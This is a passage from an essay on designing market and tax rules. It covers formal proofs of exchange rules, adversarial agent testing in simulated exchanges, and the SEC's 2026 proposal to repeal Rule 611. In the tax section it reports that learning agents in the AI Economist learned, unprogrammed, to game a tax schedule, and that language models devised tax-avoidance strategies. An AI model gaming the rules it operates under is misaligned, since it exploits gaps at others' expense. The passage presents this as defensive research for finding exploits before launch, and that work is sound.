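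All the properties so far describe what the exchange does, but a designer worried about exploits would rather prove something about what traders can gain. This is possible for some auctions. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 can't gain by bidding more or less than $100, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), a survey, reports that software verified this property for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second, after researchers simplified the problem.

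*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) covers a harder kind of auction, in which people bid on bundles of goods. It proves a more modest property, that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome. Stock exchanges and power markets have no comparable theorem about honesty. Their participants routinely gain by adapting to the rules, so a designer would have to define which gains are acceptable before proving one.

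### Filing the rules as code

A venue could file an executable specification with the regulator in place of prose. Aesthetic Integration proposed this to the SEC in November 2015, when IEX, then a dark pool, was applying to become an exchange. Under the proposal, IEX would file its rules in a formal language, run them against each day's trading, and report any difference between the two. The SEC would use a prover to look for unlawful behaviour in the filed rules.

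The company argued that the format of disclosure caused the SEC more difficulty than the amount. The EDGA case supports this, because a daily comparison with the filed rules would have flagged Hide Not Slide's time stamps the first time they changed who traded.

The SEC (2010) had already proposed something similar for asset-backed securities, which pay investors out of pools of loans. With each prospectus, issuers would file a computer program that expressed the contract's payment rules as Python source code. In response, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2010) warned in *Taking the Plunge* of substantial difficulty, significant cost and "unsettling potential liability". The idea was still only a proposal five years later, when Cheng (2015), an SEC lawyer, wrote a memo recording a meeting about it with the software company Intex Solutions. The memo attaches a paper that uses the proposal as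 a case study in poor cost-benefit analysis.

Executable rules for trading venues have got no further. Aesthetic Integration argued for them in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission about automated trading (Aesthetic Integration (2016)). It also met SEC staff on May 8, 2018, while the agency was preparing new disclosure requirements for dark pools, according to the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule*. The SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) then introduced a more detailed form, but venues fill it in with prose. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore (2024)) still described formal venue rules as a pressing need.

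Cost is probably a weaker objection than liability. Aesthetic Integration said it modelled the UBS filing in less than a week and that an exchange would take a month at most. A vendor's estimate deserves some doubt, but even several times as much work would cost little compared with a $14 million penalty. Liability is harder to resolve, because if the code and the prose disagree, someone has to decide which one binds the exchange, and a trader who relied on the other will feel cheated.

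AI agents create an objection to publishing executable rulebooks that nobody raised in 2010. An attacker could use the code to test ideas for free, as attackers already can with smart contracts. But brokers, researchers and the exchange itself could also test it, and an exploit that many people can find is likely to come to light sooner. A sensible compromise would be to file the code confidentially, give the regulator and hired testers time to test it, and publish it at launch.

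Some venues have voluntarily adopted parts of this approach. *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a promotional page for OCaml, the programming language on which Imandra is based, describes a 2017 project with Goldman Sachs. Imandra modelled the auction book of the bank's SIGMA X MTF trading venue and proved properties about its fairness, and the models were used in production to check live trading.

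A venue can prove that it followed its rules without revealing anyone's orders. *Achieving Trust without Disclosure* (Parkes, Thorpe and Li) explains how a dark pool could publish encrypted orders and a cryptographic proof that anyone could use to check that the resulting trades were correct. Lighter, a cryptocurrency exchange, does something similar. According to an audit by zkSecurity, its system generates a proof for every block of transactions, including the matching of orders.

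In the fastest version that Parkes and colleagues describe, the operator still sees the orders and could leak them to a favoured client. UBS similarly sent a high-frequency firm the spreadsheet that identified retail orders, and every trade on that spreadsheet could still have followed the rules.

### Using language models to translate

Translating rules into a form a computer can check has taken the most work, and several papers from 2026 use language models for part of it. Most pair the model with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. The solver does the reasoning after the model translates the prose, so the result no longer depends on the model's arithmetic.

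In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to turn the terms of corporate loans into formulas for a solver. They chose small models because lenders can run them on their own computers and keep the contracts confidential. Few worked examples of these translations exist, so they used the numerical limits in the contracts to reward the models. If a loan caps debt at four times earnings, for example, a good formula should accept 3.9 and reject 4.1. They built a test from 143 loan agreements and 2,527 questions. Their system caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors in other language models' financial analyses.

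Other work is closer to trading. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) expresses two US rules on brokers' risk controls and supervision in Lean, another proof assistant, so that software can block a trading agent's action unless it provably complies. A person led the translation. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) uses language models to generate compliance tests, drawing on the rulebooks of exchanges including NYSE, Nasdaq and Tokyo. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) combines a language model with a solver to analyse financial law.

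Loan terms are easier to formalize than order types because checking a cap on debt takes a single comparison, while an order's rank can depend on everything that has happened in the order book since it arrived. None of these results shows that a model could translate EDGX's rulebook correctly.

The worst errors would come from what a rulebook leaves out. The rules of the hypothetical exchange, for example, don't cover the time stamp of an enlarged order. A model translating them might fill the gap with what most exchanges do, which is to assign a new time stamp. The prover would then find a proof, and the designer would trust it even though the live system still had the loophole.

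One defence is to have two models, or a model and a person, translate the same text separately. A solver can then search for orders that the two versions treat differently, and each difference points to a sentence that the designer should rewrite. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* describes how researchers used a proof assistant to show that a specification of an auction close to the textbook was equivalent to one suited to running as a program.

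### Where a proof stops

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, and that property may be wrong. Ignatovich and Passmore also tested whether, of two otherwise equal orders in the UBS pool, the one with the more aggressive price always trades first. The prover found a counterexample caused by an intended feature. Clients could choose a setting that stopped an order pegged to the midpoint from trading when its limit price was worse than the midpoint. The rule was correct, but the property needed an exception for this setting.

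The opposite mistake, choosing a property that is too weak, is more dangerous because the proof gives false reassurance. A designer who proved only that California's make-whole payments gave every scheduled plant at least its bid would have approved the formula that JPMorgan exploited. The designer also needed to prove an upper limit, such as that no plant receives more than its bid or its market revenue, whichever is higher.

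Proofs also take the outside world as given. Garg and Sarswat's checker accepts the exchange's time stamps even if the exchange assigned them unfairly. The UBS model treats the NBBO as an outside input, but a trader can change it, as fast firms did when they combined a purchase on another exchange with a sweep order to EDGX. A model of EDGX alone would include the offer's disappearance but not that the firm at the front of the queue caused it. A proof about Mango Markets' program alone would likewise have missed Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges. A designer can extend the model to cover the other venue, but each addition makes the proof harder, and some venue will always be left out.

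Finally, a rule can work as specified and still be unfair. A prover could confirm that EDGA's software matches the description of Hide Not Slide that the SEC approved. If the designer instead used it to check whether the earlier of two bids with the same limit price always trades first, it could return the two $8.00 bids from the SEC's example as a counterexample. Both results would be correct, and someone would still have to decide which property the market should have.

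## Testing rules with adversarial agents before launch

Besides proving properties of the rules, a designer can search for exploits by building a copy of the market and rewarding agents for making money in it. This is a form of adversarial testing, which means paying people or programming agents to look for exploits before real participants do. The designer doesn't have to guess what an exploit will look like, because any unexplained profit is a sign that there may be one. No exchange appears to have published a complete test of this kind, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

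### Building the test exchange

The simulator should run the exchange's own matching code, which ranks orders and executes trades, rather than a simplified copy. It should also accept every order type and charge the real fees, because a few tenths of a cent can determine whether an exploit is profitable.

Much of the remaining software already exists. ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) is an open-source simulator in which tens of thousands of agents can trade on one exchange. It keeps time in nanoseconds and delays each message according to the sender's network connection and how long the sender took to compute it. Agents communicate only through messages modelled on Nasdaq's. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) describes putting learning agents into ABIDES, and Byrd later used the simulator for the spoofing experiment.

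The exchange in the 2019 version accepted only limit orders, cancellations and requests for information. It had no opening auction, no price sliding and no way to enlarge a waiting order, so an agent practising there could not have discovered the advantage of Hide Not Slide or the time-stamp loophole in the hypothetical exchange. A designer could keep the clock, the network and the trading agents, and replace the simulated exchange with the real matching code.

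The simulator also needs ordinary traders, since an exploit usually profits at someone else's expense. The easiest way to supply them is to replay a day of recorded orders, but those orders don't respond to what the search agent does. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used ABIDES to compare replay with a simulation whose traders react. Reactions matter because a recorded trader can't be fooled by a false order, or leave the exchange after repeatedly losing a place in the queue. A reasonable mix would include market makers, small investors, and brokers splitting up large orders, in numbers that reproduce the real market's spreads, volumes and queue lengths.

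### Switching off one rule at a time

An agent that makes money may simply be a good trader. To find out how much of its profit depends on a particular rule, the designer can change that rule, retrain the agent and measure how much its profit falls. Some rules are supposed to help traders, so the designer can also compare the agent with an ordinary market maker in the same simulation.

Suppose the hypothetical exchange runs this test before it opens. Nobody there has noticed that enlarged orders keep their old time stamps. All the figures are invented:

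| Version of the exchange | Search agent's daily profit | Ordinary market maker's daily profit | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules as drafted | $14,000 | $3,000 | – |
| No rebate | $10,000 | −$800 | $200 |
| No post-only instruction | $13,800 | $2,900 | $100 |
| New time stamp for enlarged orders | $4,000 | $4,500 | $11,500 |

The score is the amount the rule adds to the agent's profit minus the amount it adds to the market maker's. The rebate adds $4,000 a day for the agent and $3,800 for the market maker, a score of $200, so it mostly works as intended. Keeping the old time stamp adds $10,000 for the agent and costs the market maker $1,500, a score of $11,500. The designer can now search the agent's log for enlarged orders to see how it exploits the time stamp rule.

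Retraining the agent matters because replaying the old strategy under the new rule would show only that its profit falls, while a different trick might work just as well. Here the retrained agent earns slightly less than the market maker, so there is no sign of a second exploit.

Switching off a rule also requires choosing an alternative, because the exchange still has to do something with the order. The simplest alternative is usually best, such as giving an enlarged order a new time stamp or canceling an order that would otherwise slide.

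Luck can hide small effects. Suppose daily profit has a standard deviation of $20,000. With 100 independent simulated days for each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$20,000 × √(2/100) ≈ $2,800.

The noise would hide a $200 effect but not a $10,000 one. ABIDES can reduce it by running the same day twice with a single change. It gives each agent its own stream of random numbers, so changing the search agent's behaviour doesn't alter the numbers the others draw. If this pairing cut the standard deviation of the daily difference to $5,000, the standard error over 100 days would be $500.

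Changing one rule at a time can still miss an exploit if the agent has a substitute for it. If the exchange also let traders keep an old time stamp when they moved an order between accounts, closing either route would barely reduce the agent's profit, since it could use the other. The designer would have to switch off both at once. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs, which is feasible to test if the simulator is fast. The designer could also start with a plain exchange and add one rule at a time.

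The measured effect of a change to a market can depend heavily on which other changes have already been made. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Making liquidity ideal raised the market's overall score by 0.37 when it was the first change, but had no effect when it was the last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. A designer who tests changes in only one order could therefore misjudge which rule is causing a problem.

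### Choosing the searchers

Language-model agents are a sensible place to start, because they can read the rulebook and suggest promising combinations with little compute. Learning agents can then find the best order sizes and timing. They can also search without suggestions, in case the language models missed something.

Some agents should see the rulebook and others should not, because the difference between their results is informative:

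| With the rulebook | Without the rulebook | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the exploit | Misses it | The text gives it away, but trial and error is slow |
| Misses it | Finds the exploit | The text is wrong, incomplete or hard to follow |
| Finds the exploit | Finds the exploit | Traders will probably find it soon after launch |
| Misses it | Misses it | There is no exploit, or both searchers are too weak |

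A further agent could read the matching code itself, to show what an employee or anyone who stole the code could find.

The computing budget for testing should at least match what a trader would spend. A firm that sees a 2% chance of finding an exploit worth $10 million can justify spending up to $200,000 on the search. The designer has reason to spend more, because many firms will search and only one has to succeed.

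### Tokyo's simulated tick sizes

JPX, the parent company of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, has published simulation studies of market rules since 2013. *An agent-based model for designing a financial market that works well* (Mizuta, 2019) describes one of these studies, about when an exchange loses business to a rival with a smaller tick size.

The simulation had two markets that differed only in tick size and initial share of trading. Market A began with 90% of the volume and market B with 10%. A thousand agents took turns to place one-share orders at prices based on the stock's fundamental value, recent price changes and chance. If one market offered a better price for an immediate trade, the agent went there. Otherwise it chose at random, favouring the market with more recent volume. After 500 simulated days, market A's share was as follows, with ticks as a percentage of the stock's price:

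| Market A's tick | Market B's tick: 0.01% | Market B's tick: 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 70% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 92% | 77% |

Market A lost nearly all its trading to a rival with a smaller tick once its own tick reached about 0.05%, roughly how much the price naturally moved from one step to the next. When Market A's tick was below that size, the rival took much less of its trading. In 2012 data on 439 Tokyo stocks, rival venues similarly took more of the trading where Tokyo's ticks were large.

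The Tokyo exchange then cut its tick sizes by a factor of two to ten, in three phases between January 2014 and September 2015. The first phase affected only 39 stocks, according to *A Tale of Two Consequences* (2016) by Hadj Taieb and Vasseur, who worked at the broker Nomura. A small first phase gives a designer real data to compare with the simulation before the rule applies everywhere. In *How to predict the consequences of a tick value change?* (2015), Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum used the Tokyo pilot to test a method of forecasting the effects of tick size changes.

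Mizuta's agents followed fixed formulas, so they could not have discovered an exploit. Fixed formulas suited the question Mizuta was studying, and Mizuta argues for keeping such models simple because one with too many settings can produce almost any result. *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) instead used learning agents, in a study of tick size. Smaller ticks reduced the agents' wealth in the long run but had no clear relationship with the number of crashes. The study measured the health of the whole market. A test for exploits would also need to check whether one agent was earning far more than the rest, and why.

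JPX has since published simulations of faster trading systems, batch auctions, and fees and rebates. In 2026 the Tokyo Stock Exchange responded to comments on a plan for new tick sizes and for closing auctions that end at a random moment in the last 30 seconds. A search agent could test the random ending by placing large orders to mislead other traders and trying to cancel them before the auction closes.

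### A tax schedule that agents learned to game

People also search the detailed rules of tax law for profitable gaps. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) let a simulated government design an income tax while simulated taxpayers learned to respond to it.

In each simulation, four or ten taxpayer agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses over ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a learning agent acting as the government set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the taxpayers. Each taxpayer's reward rose with its after-tax income and fell with the work it did. The government's reward was a measure of social welfare.

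High earners learned to shift work, and so income, from one year to another, which put more of it in brackets with low rates. Nobody had programmed this trick. An invented schedule shows why it pays. Suppose a person earns 200 coins over two years, and the tax rate changes at 100 coins a year:

| Tax rates | 100 coins each year | 200 coins, then none |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 100 coins, 10% above | 80 coins of tax | 50 coins of tax |
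| 10% up to 100 coins, 40% above | 20 coins of tax | 50 coins of tax |

Bunching income into one year saves tax only when the rate falls at higher incomes. The government in the simulation had set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on the bracket above. Under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income, the agents did not bunch their income.

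Even with the gaming, the learned schedule outperformed one based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four taxpayers, it raised one measure of welfare by 8% and another, the product of equality and productivity, by 12%. With ten taxpayers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. A designer may therefore decide to tolerate an exploit if closing it would do more harm than good.

The experiment also showed the danger of predicting behaviour from past data. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly income responds to tax rates. A standard statistical estimate from the simulation's records was about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the taxpayers traded with one another. When tax on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents earned less too.

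Zheng and colleagues warn against applying these results to real economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on excluding any taxpayer behaviour outside the model. The simulated taxpayers could not hide income, for example. *LLM Economist* (2025) used a language model to set tax rates. In one comparison, the language model's schedule improved on the baseline by 93%, while a schedule from a more conventional search improved on it by 114%.

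### Searching tax law for shelters

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would search draft tax laws, regulations and court opinions for ways to combine them with existing law to avoid tax. Officials could then change the draft before anyone used the combination.

One of their examples shows what such software would look for. In 1974 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that a company had a tax basis of zero in shares it had received in exchange for its own stock. Basis is normally what the owner paid for an asset, and a low basis means a larger taxable gain on a sale, so the ruling looked bad for taxpayers. But another provision taxed American assets held by a foreign subsidiary according to their basis. The accounting firm PwC marketed a scheme in which the subsidiary put cash and some of its own stock into a new US company and received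 that company's shares. Under the ruling, those shares had a basis of zero, so the cash supposedly escaped tax. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

Checking a new rule takes much less work than searching all the old ones. If there are 100,000 tax authorities (statutes, rulings and so on) and a shelter combines two of them, a new authority requires 100,000 checks, while searching every existing pair requires 4,999,950,000. An exchange can save work in the same way by testing each amendment before filing it. With 1,000 existing rules, it would have to check 1,000 pairs for each new rule, compared with 499,500 for the whole rulebook.

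Blair-Stanek and colleagues considered missing a shelter worse than raising a false alarm, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting bad ideas but poor at foreseeing new ones. Three years later, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 36 known tax strategies. OpenAI's o1-preview received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to devise a strategy. An expert gave it full marks on 11 of the 36, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on 7.

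One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. An investment fund would make two opposite bets and sell the losing one while a client owned most of the fund, giving the client most of the tax loss. Other investors would then put in money, and the fund would sell the winning bet, passing most of the taxable gain to them. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) concluded that the strategy would probably fail in court but called it a "wake-up call".

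The models were worse at recognising strategies that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it would definitely fail. Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of the 36 altered strategies viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 14 viable and o3 called 12. Newer models may do better, but in these tests a person had to check the results. Each of the 36 strategies took at least nine hours to prepare. Many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so at that rate the set would have cost more than $300,000.

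A market simulator avoids much of this expense because it can execute a proposed strategy and count the profit. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a similar prototype for tax, which simulates what taxpayers could do under a coded version of the law. The main bottleneck was turning the law into code. Exchanges have a large advantage because their matching rules are already code.

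### How much a clean result is worth

If test agents find no way to exploit a set of rules, they may just be too weak to find one. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when their simulated government started learning before the taxpayers had learned to respond sensibly. The taxpayers' behaviour gave misleading signals, so the government failed to improve its tax rates. The researchers fixed this by first training the taxpayers on a wide range of random taxes. A designer should likewise let agents practise on many versions of the rules before judging any one version.

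Planting known exploits is a way to measure how good the search is. Suppose the designer believes there is a 30% chance that the draft rules contain a serious exploit. Before the search, a colleague secretly adds ten known exploits to test versions of the exchange. If the agents find eight of the ten and nothing else, the chance that a real exploit remains is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

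If they find only two, the chance is still about 26%, so the designer has learned very little from the search. By this standard, o1-preview's 11 out of 36 would not justify much confidence. The calculation also assumes that a real exploit is no harder to find than the planted ones. Exploits that are already known were probably easier to find than those still undiscovered, so the true risk is probably higher.

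Planted exploits can't reveal what the simulator leaves out. Even with NYSE's real matching code, agents could have found the pegging problem only if they also received the data feed and could compare it with their own orders. To find the trick of buying the last shares elsewhere and sending a sweep order to EDGX, they would need a simulator with a second exchange. California's faulty make-whole formula was in the payment calculation, so a simulator that copied the tariff's text would have left it out.

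The test should include the data feed, the billing system and at least one rival venue. If the market already operates, the designer can run a past day's orders through the test system and check that it produces the same trades and payments. A new market has no past orders to run, which is a good reason to begin with a few products and low trading limits.

### Keeping the results away from traders

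A successful test produces a working exploit, and someone has to keep it secret until the designer fixes the rule. The trained agent needs as much protection as the written report, because anyone who copies the agent can use the exploit without understanding it. If the designer rents a language model from an outside company, that company's records may contain the exploit too.

Sales staff should not see the test results. At Direct Edge and UBS, employees explained valuable features only to selected customers. An exchange may also hesitate to close an exploit that brings in millions of orders. The results should go to the regulator and to a small group of people who may not trade in the market and whose pay doesn't depend on trading volume. Kurshan and colleagues propose independent auditors as a separate layer of oversight for AI in finance, and their framework includes adversarial testing.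 Such an auditor could run the search for exploits and report any that the exchange leaves open.

A leaked exploit does less damage before launch, when nobody can use it yet and the designer can still change the rule quickly. Searching a live rulebook is riskier because any exploit found can be used immediately. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 tax strategies. They shared the full set with IRS researchers and offered it to others who agreed to use it against tax abuse. Not publishing the other 31 also keeps them out of future models' training data, so they remain useful for testing those models.

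### Paying people to report exploits

A designer can also pay a bounty to anyone who confidentially reports an exploit. Smart-contract developers already use bounty contests, and a stock exchange or grid operator could let outsiders search its test system for exploits before launch.

The right price depends on what the finder could earn by staying quiet. Let G be the profit from using the exploit after launch and r the chance that it survives until then without anyone else reporting it. Ignoring legal risk, a finder who cares only about money will report it if the bounty B satisfies

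B > r × G.

Suppose an exploit would earn $20,000 a day for 60 days, or $1.2 million. If r is 50%, the bounty has to exceed $600,000. If many capable people are searching and r falls to 5%, it only has to exceed $60,000. Opening the contest to more searchers therefore lowers the bounty needed for each report, but more people may learn something they can use if the fix is poor.

Bounties work less well in a live market, because a firm that can already use the exploit may earn more from it in a few days than the exchange would pay for a report. An academic or a retired trader can't profit that way. A trader losing money to the exploit has a reason to report it even without a bounty, as did the trader who complained to NYSE about its pegging orders. An exchange should make these reports easy to file and track how quickly staff resolve them.

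The exchange also has to decide what counts as a report, since AI can produce almost unlimited plausible ones. In their simulated prediction market, Chen and colleagues tested two ways of paying an information-gathering agent: for new evidence or for every report. Paying for every report led the agent to submit the same evidence repeatedly, and an average of 2.22 contracts per simulated market were settled wrongly, compared with 0.80 when it was paid for new evidence.

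An exchange that offers a bounty for exploits could accept only programs that make a profit on the test system. Its software could run each program, switch off rules one at a time to see which ones the profit depends on, and reject anything that repeats a known exploit. The first person to submit a new exploit would get the bounty. People who helped write the rules should not be eligible, because they could plant an exploit and then claim the bounty.

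Mandatory reporting would cover firms that wouldn't disclose a strategy for a bounty. In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed requiring taxpayers to tell the IRS about any strategy they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the public. They feared that a large accounting firm would build such a tool first and quietly use it for its best clients. Van Durme later repeated the concern in a project update, writing that a better-funded company could be making faster progress than his team (quoted in Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*).

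Better public models have since weakened that definition. The proposed duty would not have covered the new strategy o1-preview found, because anyone could use that model. Extending the duty to all AI tools would cover ordinary legal research and send the IRS too many reports. For markets, it would be more practical to base the duty on the strategy. A firm could be required to report a strategy confidentially when most of its profit depends on one unusual rule, whether a person or a model discovered it. Firms would dispute what counts as unusual, but an exchange with a working simulator could settle many of those disputes by switching off the rule in the simulator.

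## Changing rules so that exploiting them pays less

Once a designer knows that a rule is exposed, there are four main ways to change it. Applied to Hide Not Slide, they would work like this:

| Remedy | Applied to Hide Not Slide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rule behind it | Let exchanges display bids that lock the market | Loses whatever the rule protected |
| Remove the order type | Treat every sliding order the same way | Some traders lose an option they had good reason to use |
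| Shrink the prize | Make the front of the queue worth less | May slow trading or discourage waiting orders |
| Add a general clause | Ban unfair ways of getting ahead | Traders can't be sure what is allowed |

### The proposal to repeal two rules

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed applying the first remedy to the whole US stock market by repealing two rules. Rule 611 stops venues from trading at worse prices than the best displayed elsewhere, and Rule 610(e) bans locked and crossed markets. All three sitting commissioners, all Republicans, voted for the proposal, and the other two seats were vacant, according to *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’* (Gillison, 2026). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had dissented when the agency adopted the rules in 2005.

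The SEC argues that Rule 611 failed at one of its main aims, which was to reward people for displaying orders. Hidden trading has grown ever since. The rule also gave every new exchange a captive market. Brokers have to respect each exchange's best price, so in practice they connect to every exchange and buy its data, even where hardly anyone trades. The number of exchanges has grown from eight in 2005 to 17 now, with three more approved, and ten of the 17 each handle less than 1% of US trading by value.

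The two rules also led to order types whose main purpose is compliance. The SEC says one of these, price sliding, "may mask a market participant's true trading interests", because the displayed price is worse than the one the trader would accept. Each new order type can interact with all the others, which favours firms with the computers and staff to work out the results. The retail broker Robinhood cited an estimate that exchanges offer 2,000 variations. An executive of the trading firm Optiver told an SEC roundtable that his firm uses about 50 complex order types and has to develop strategies for using them.

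Finally, the SEC considers the rules unnecessary now that fast connections link the exchanges. Brokers would still owe their customers "best execution", a duty to get the most favourable terms reasonably available.

### Small savings and a larger question about prices

The SEC's estimates of the direct savings and costs are modest:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeping up written policies for Rule 611 | $30,996 a year for each of about 305 venues and dealers |
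| Complying with the locked-market ban | $3.4 million a year for exchanges and brokers together |
| Simpler maintenance of trading and routing systems | Saves $22.8 million to $45.6 million a year in total |
| Adapting systems to the repeal | $195,000 once for each dark pool or other ATS and each of the 23 best-connected brokers |
| Revising best-execution policies | At most $6.9 million once, for all brokers together |

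The estimated maintenance saving depends on the repeal cutting the work by 5% to 10%, which the SEC calls uncertain. The table also excludes connection and data fees, which brokers could reduce by leaving small exchanges.

These sums are tiny compared with the value of the trading affected. Stocks priced above $100 accounted for more than $26 trillion of trading in the last quarter of 2025. If the repeal worsened prices on that trading by 0.01 basis points, the cost would be about $26 million a quarter, more than twice the largest estimated maintenance saving. The case for repeal depends much more on its effect on prices than on compliance costs.

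The SEC has one unusually useful piece of evidence on this. Rule 611 protects only quotes of at least one "round lot", traditionally 100 shares. On November 3, 2025 the round lot fell to 40 shares for stocks priced between about $250 and $1,000, so 40-share quotes in those stocks gained protection. SEC staff measured how often trades away from exchanges took place at a worse price than such a quote:

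| 40-share trades away from exchanges | October 2025 | November and December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks whose round lot fell to 40 shares | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Stocks whose round lot stayed at 100 shares | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The data can't show whether legal protection caused the fall, because the change also put the 40-share quotes into the NBBO and the public data feed. Brokers judge dealers against the NBBO, which would survive the repeal of Rule 611. If the fall came from the new benchmark, the repeal would do little harm, but if it came from the legal protection, more customers would get worse prices.

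Other evidence suggests the harm would be limited. Rule 611 doesn't apply before the market opens or after it closes, and trades in company stocks at worse prices are only slightly more common then (0.5% before the open and 0.4% after the close, compared with 0.3% during the day). However, some firms keep following the rule outside those hours. Joe Mecane, the former NYSE executive who testified to the Senate in 2012 and now works for Citadel Securities, said at an SEC roundtable that his firm does this.

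The SEC expects little change in average prices for small investors, most of whose immediate orders go to dealers known as wholesalers. Wholesalers compete on their average price relative to the NBBO, so they can give some customers worse prices and make up for it with others. When a better but unprotected quote was available for a retail trade of 5 to 40 shares, wholesalers traded at a worse price than that quote about 15% to 17% of the time. Across all off-exchange 40-share trades made while such a quote was available, ignoring it cost an average of about 0.32 basis points, or 32 cents per $10,000 traded.

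### Who objected

Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, urged the SEC in an August 2026 letter to keep Rule 611. According to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*, which draws on a Reuters review of the letter, the firm said repeal could hurt retail investors and public exchanges, and that the SEC had not shown the benefits outweighed the risks.

Citadel Securities could gain or lose from repeal. The SEC acknowledges that if wholesalers began ignoring better displayed quotes, money would pass from retail investors to them, which would give the firm a reason to support repeal. But allowing locked markets could narrow the spread on exchanges, sometimes to zero, and force wholesalers to offer better prices. The firm's commercial position is therefore not a good reason to dismiss its objection or to give it extra weight.

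Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, an advocacy group, also opposed the repeal, saying the rules save investors billions of dollars a year (AFREF, 2026). Joshua Clifton, an individual investor, feared a two-tier market in which institutions have the technology to demand the best price and small investors don't (*Comment on File No. S7-2026-20*, 2026). MEMX (2026), an exchange, warned that repealing Rule 611 without other changes to promote competition would reduce the number of displayed orders.

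The SEC also has support from many of those who wrote letters, who agree that Rule 611 increased the number of exchanges and scattered trading among them, according to Schmerken (2026), in *SEC’s Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate*. The alternatives the SEC considered include protecting only exchanges with enough trading, exempting large trades, and allowing locked but not crossed markets.

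The comment period closed on August 17, 2026. In October, a senior SEC official said that Rule 611 would likely end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Both existing rules remain in force until the SEC adopts a final rule.

### Which order types would lose their purpose

Without the ban, the exchange in the earlier $8.00 example could display both bids at $8.00 as soon as they arrived. The bid that arrived first would be first in the queue, so Hide Not Slide would no longer give an advantage.

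| Order type | Why it exists | After a repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Intermarket sweep order | Tells an exchange that the sender has dealt with better prices elsewhere | No longer needed |
| Price sliding | Avoids locking another exchange's quote | Mostly unnecessary |
| Post-only order | Avoids paying a fee for an immediate trade | Useful as long as exchanges pay rebates |
| Midpoint order | Trades halfway between the best bid and offer | Still useful, but needs a rule for crossed markets |

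Some price sliding could continue after the repeal because of post-only orders. If a post-only bid at $10.01 meets an offer at $10.01 on the same exchange, the two can't trade, so the exchange must reject the bid, change its price, or lock its own book. Exchanges could also keep their bans, since the repeal would not cancel the rules they wrote to comply with Rule 610(e), though the SEC expects most of them to change those rules.

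### Exploits that a repeal could open

Nobody can know in advance how traders would use the new freedom, but the release is detailed enough to suggest where a designer should look.

Most dark pools stop matching orders when the market is crossed, so a trader could interrupt them by displaying a small bid above the best offer. Suppose the best offer is $8.00 and the trader bids $8.01 for 100 shares on another exchange. Someone will probably buy at $8.00 and sell to the trader at $8.01, which costs the trader about $1, plus or minus fees. The interruption might last a fraction of a millisecond in an actively traded stock, but it could last much longer in a stock that few people watch.

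The SEC relies on that second trader to uncross the market quickly. With a one-cent cross and a fee of 0.3 cents on each side, the trader earns 0.4 cents a share. With the planned half-cent tick and lower fee cap of 0.1 cents, the trader would earn 0.3 cents a share on a half-cent cross. But if the SEC introduced the half-cent tick and postponed the lower cap, the trader could lose 0.1 cents a share on the same cross. Rule designers who rely on a trader's profit as a safeguard need to check that it is still there whenever a fee or tick size changes.

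Crossed markets also affect brokers' and venues' reports on the quality of their trades. The SEC excludes orders that would be measured against an NBBO crossed for 30 seconds or more, so someone with bad trades to hide would benefit from a long cross. Data on small unprotected quotes, which are already allowed to cross, suggest that this is a risk mainly in unusual cases. High-priced stocks had crossed quotes for an average of only 0.3% of the day, but in the most extreme 1% of cases among stocks with wide spreads, quotes were crossed for at least 4.7% of the day.

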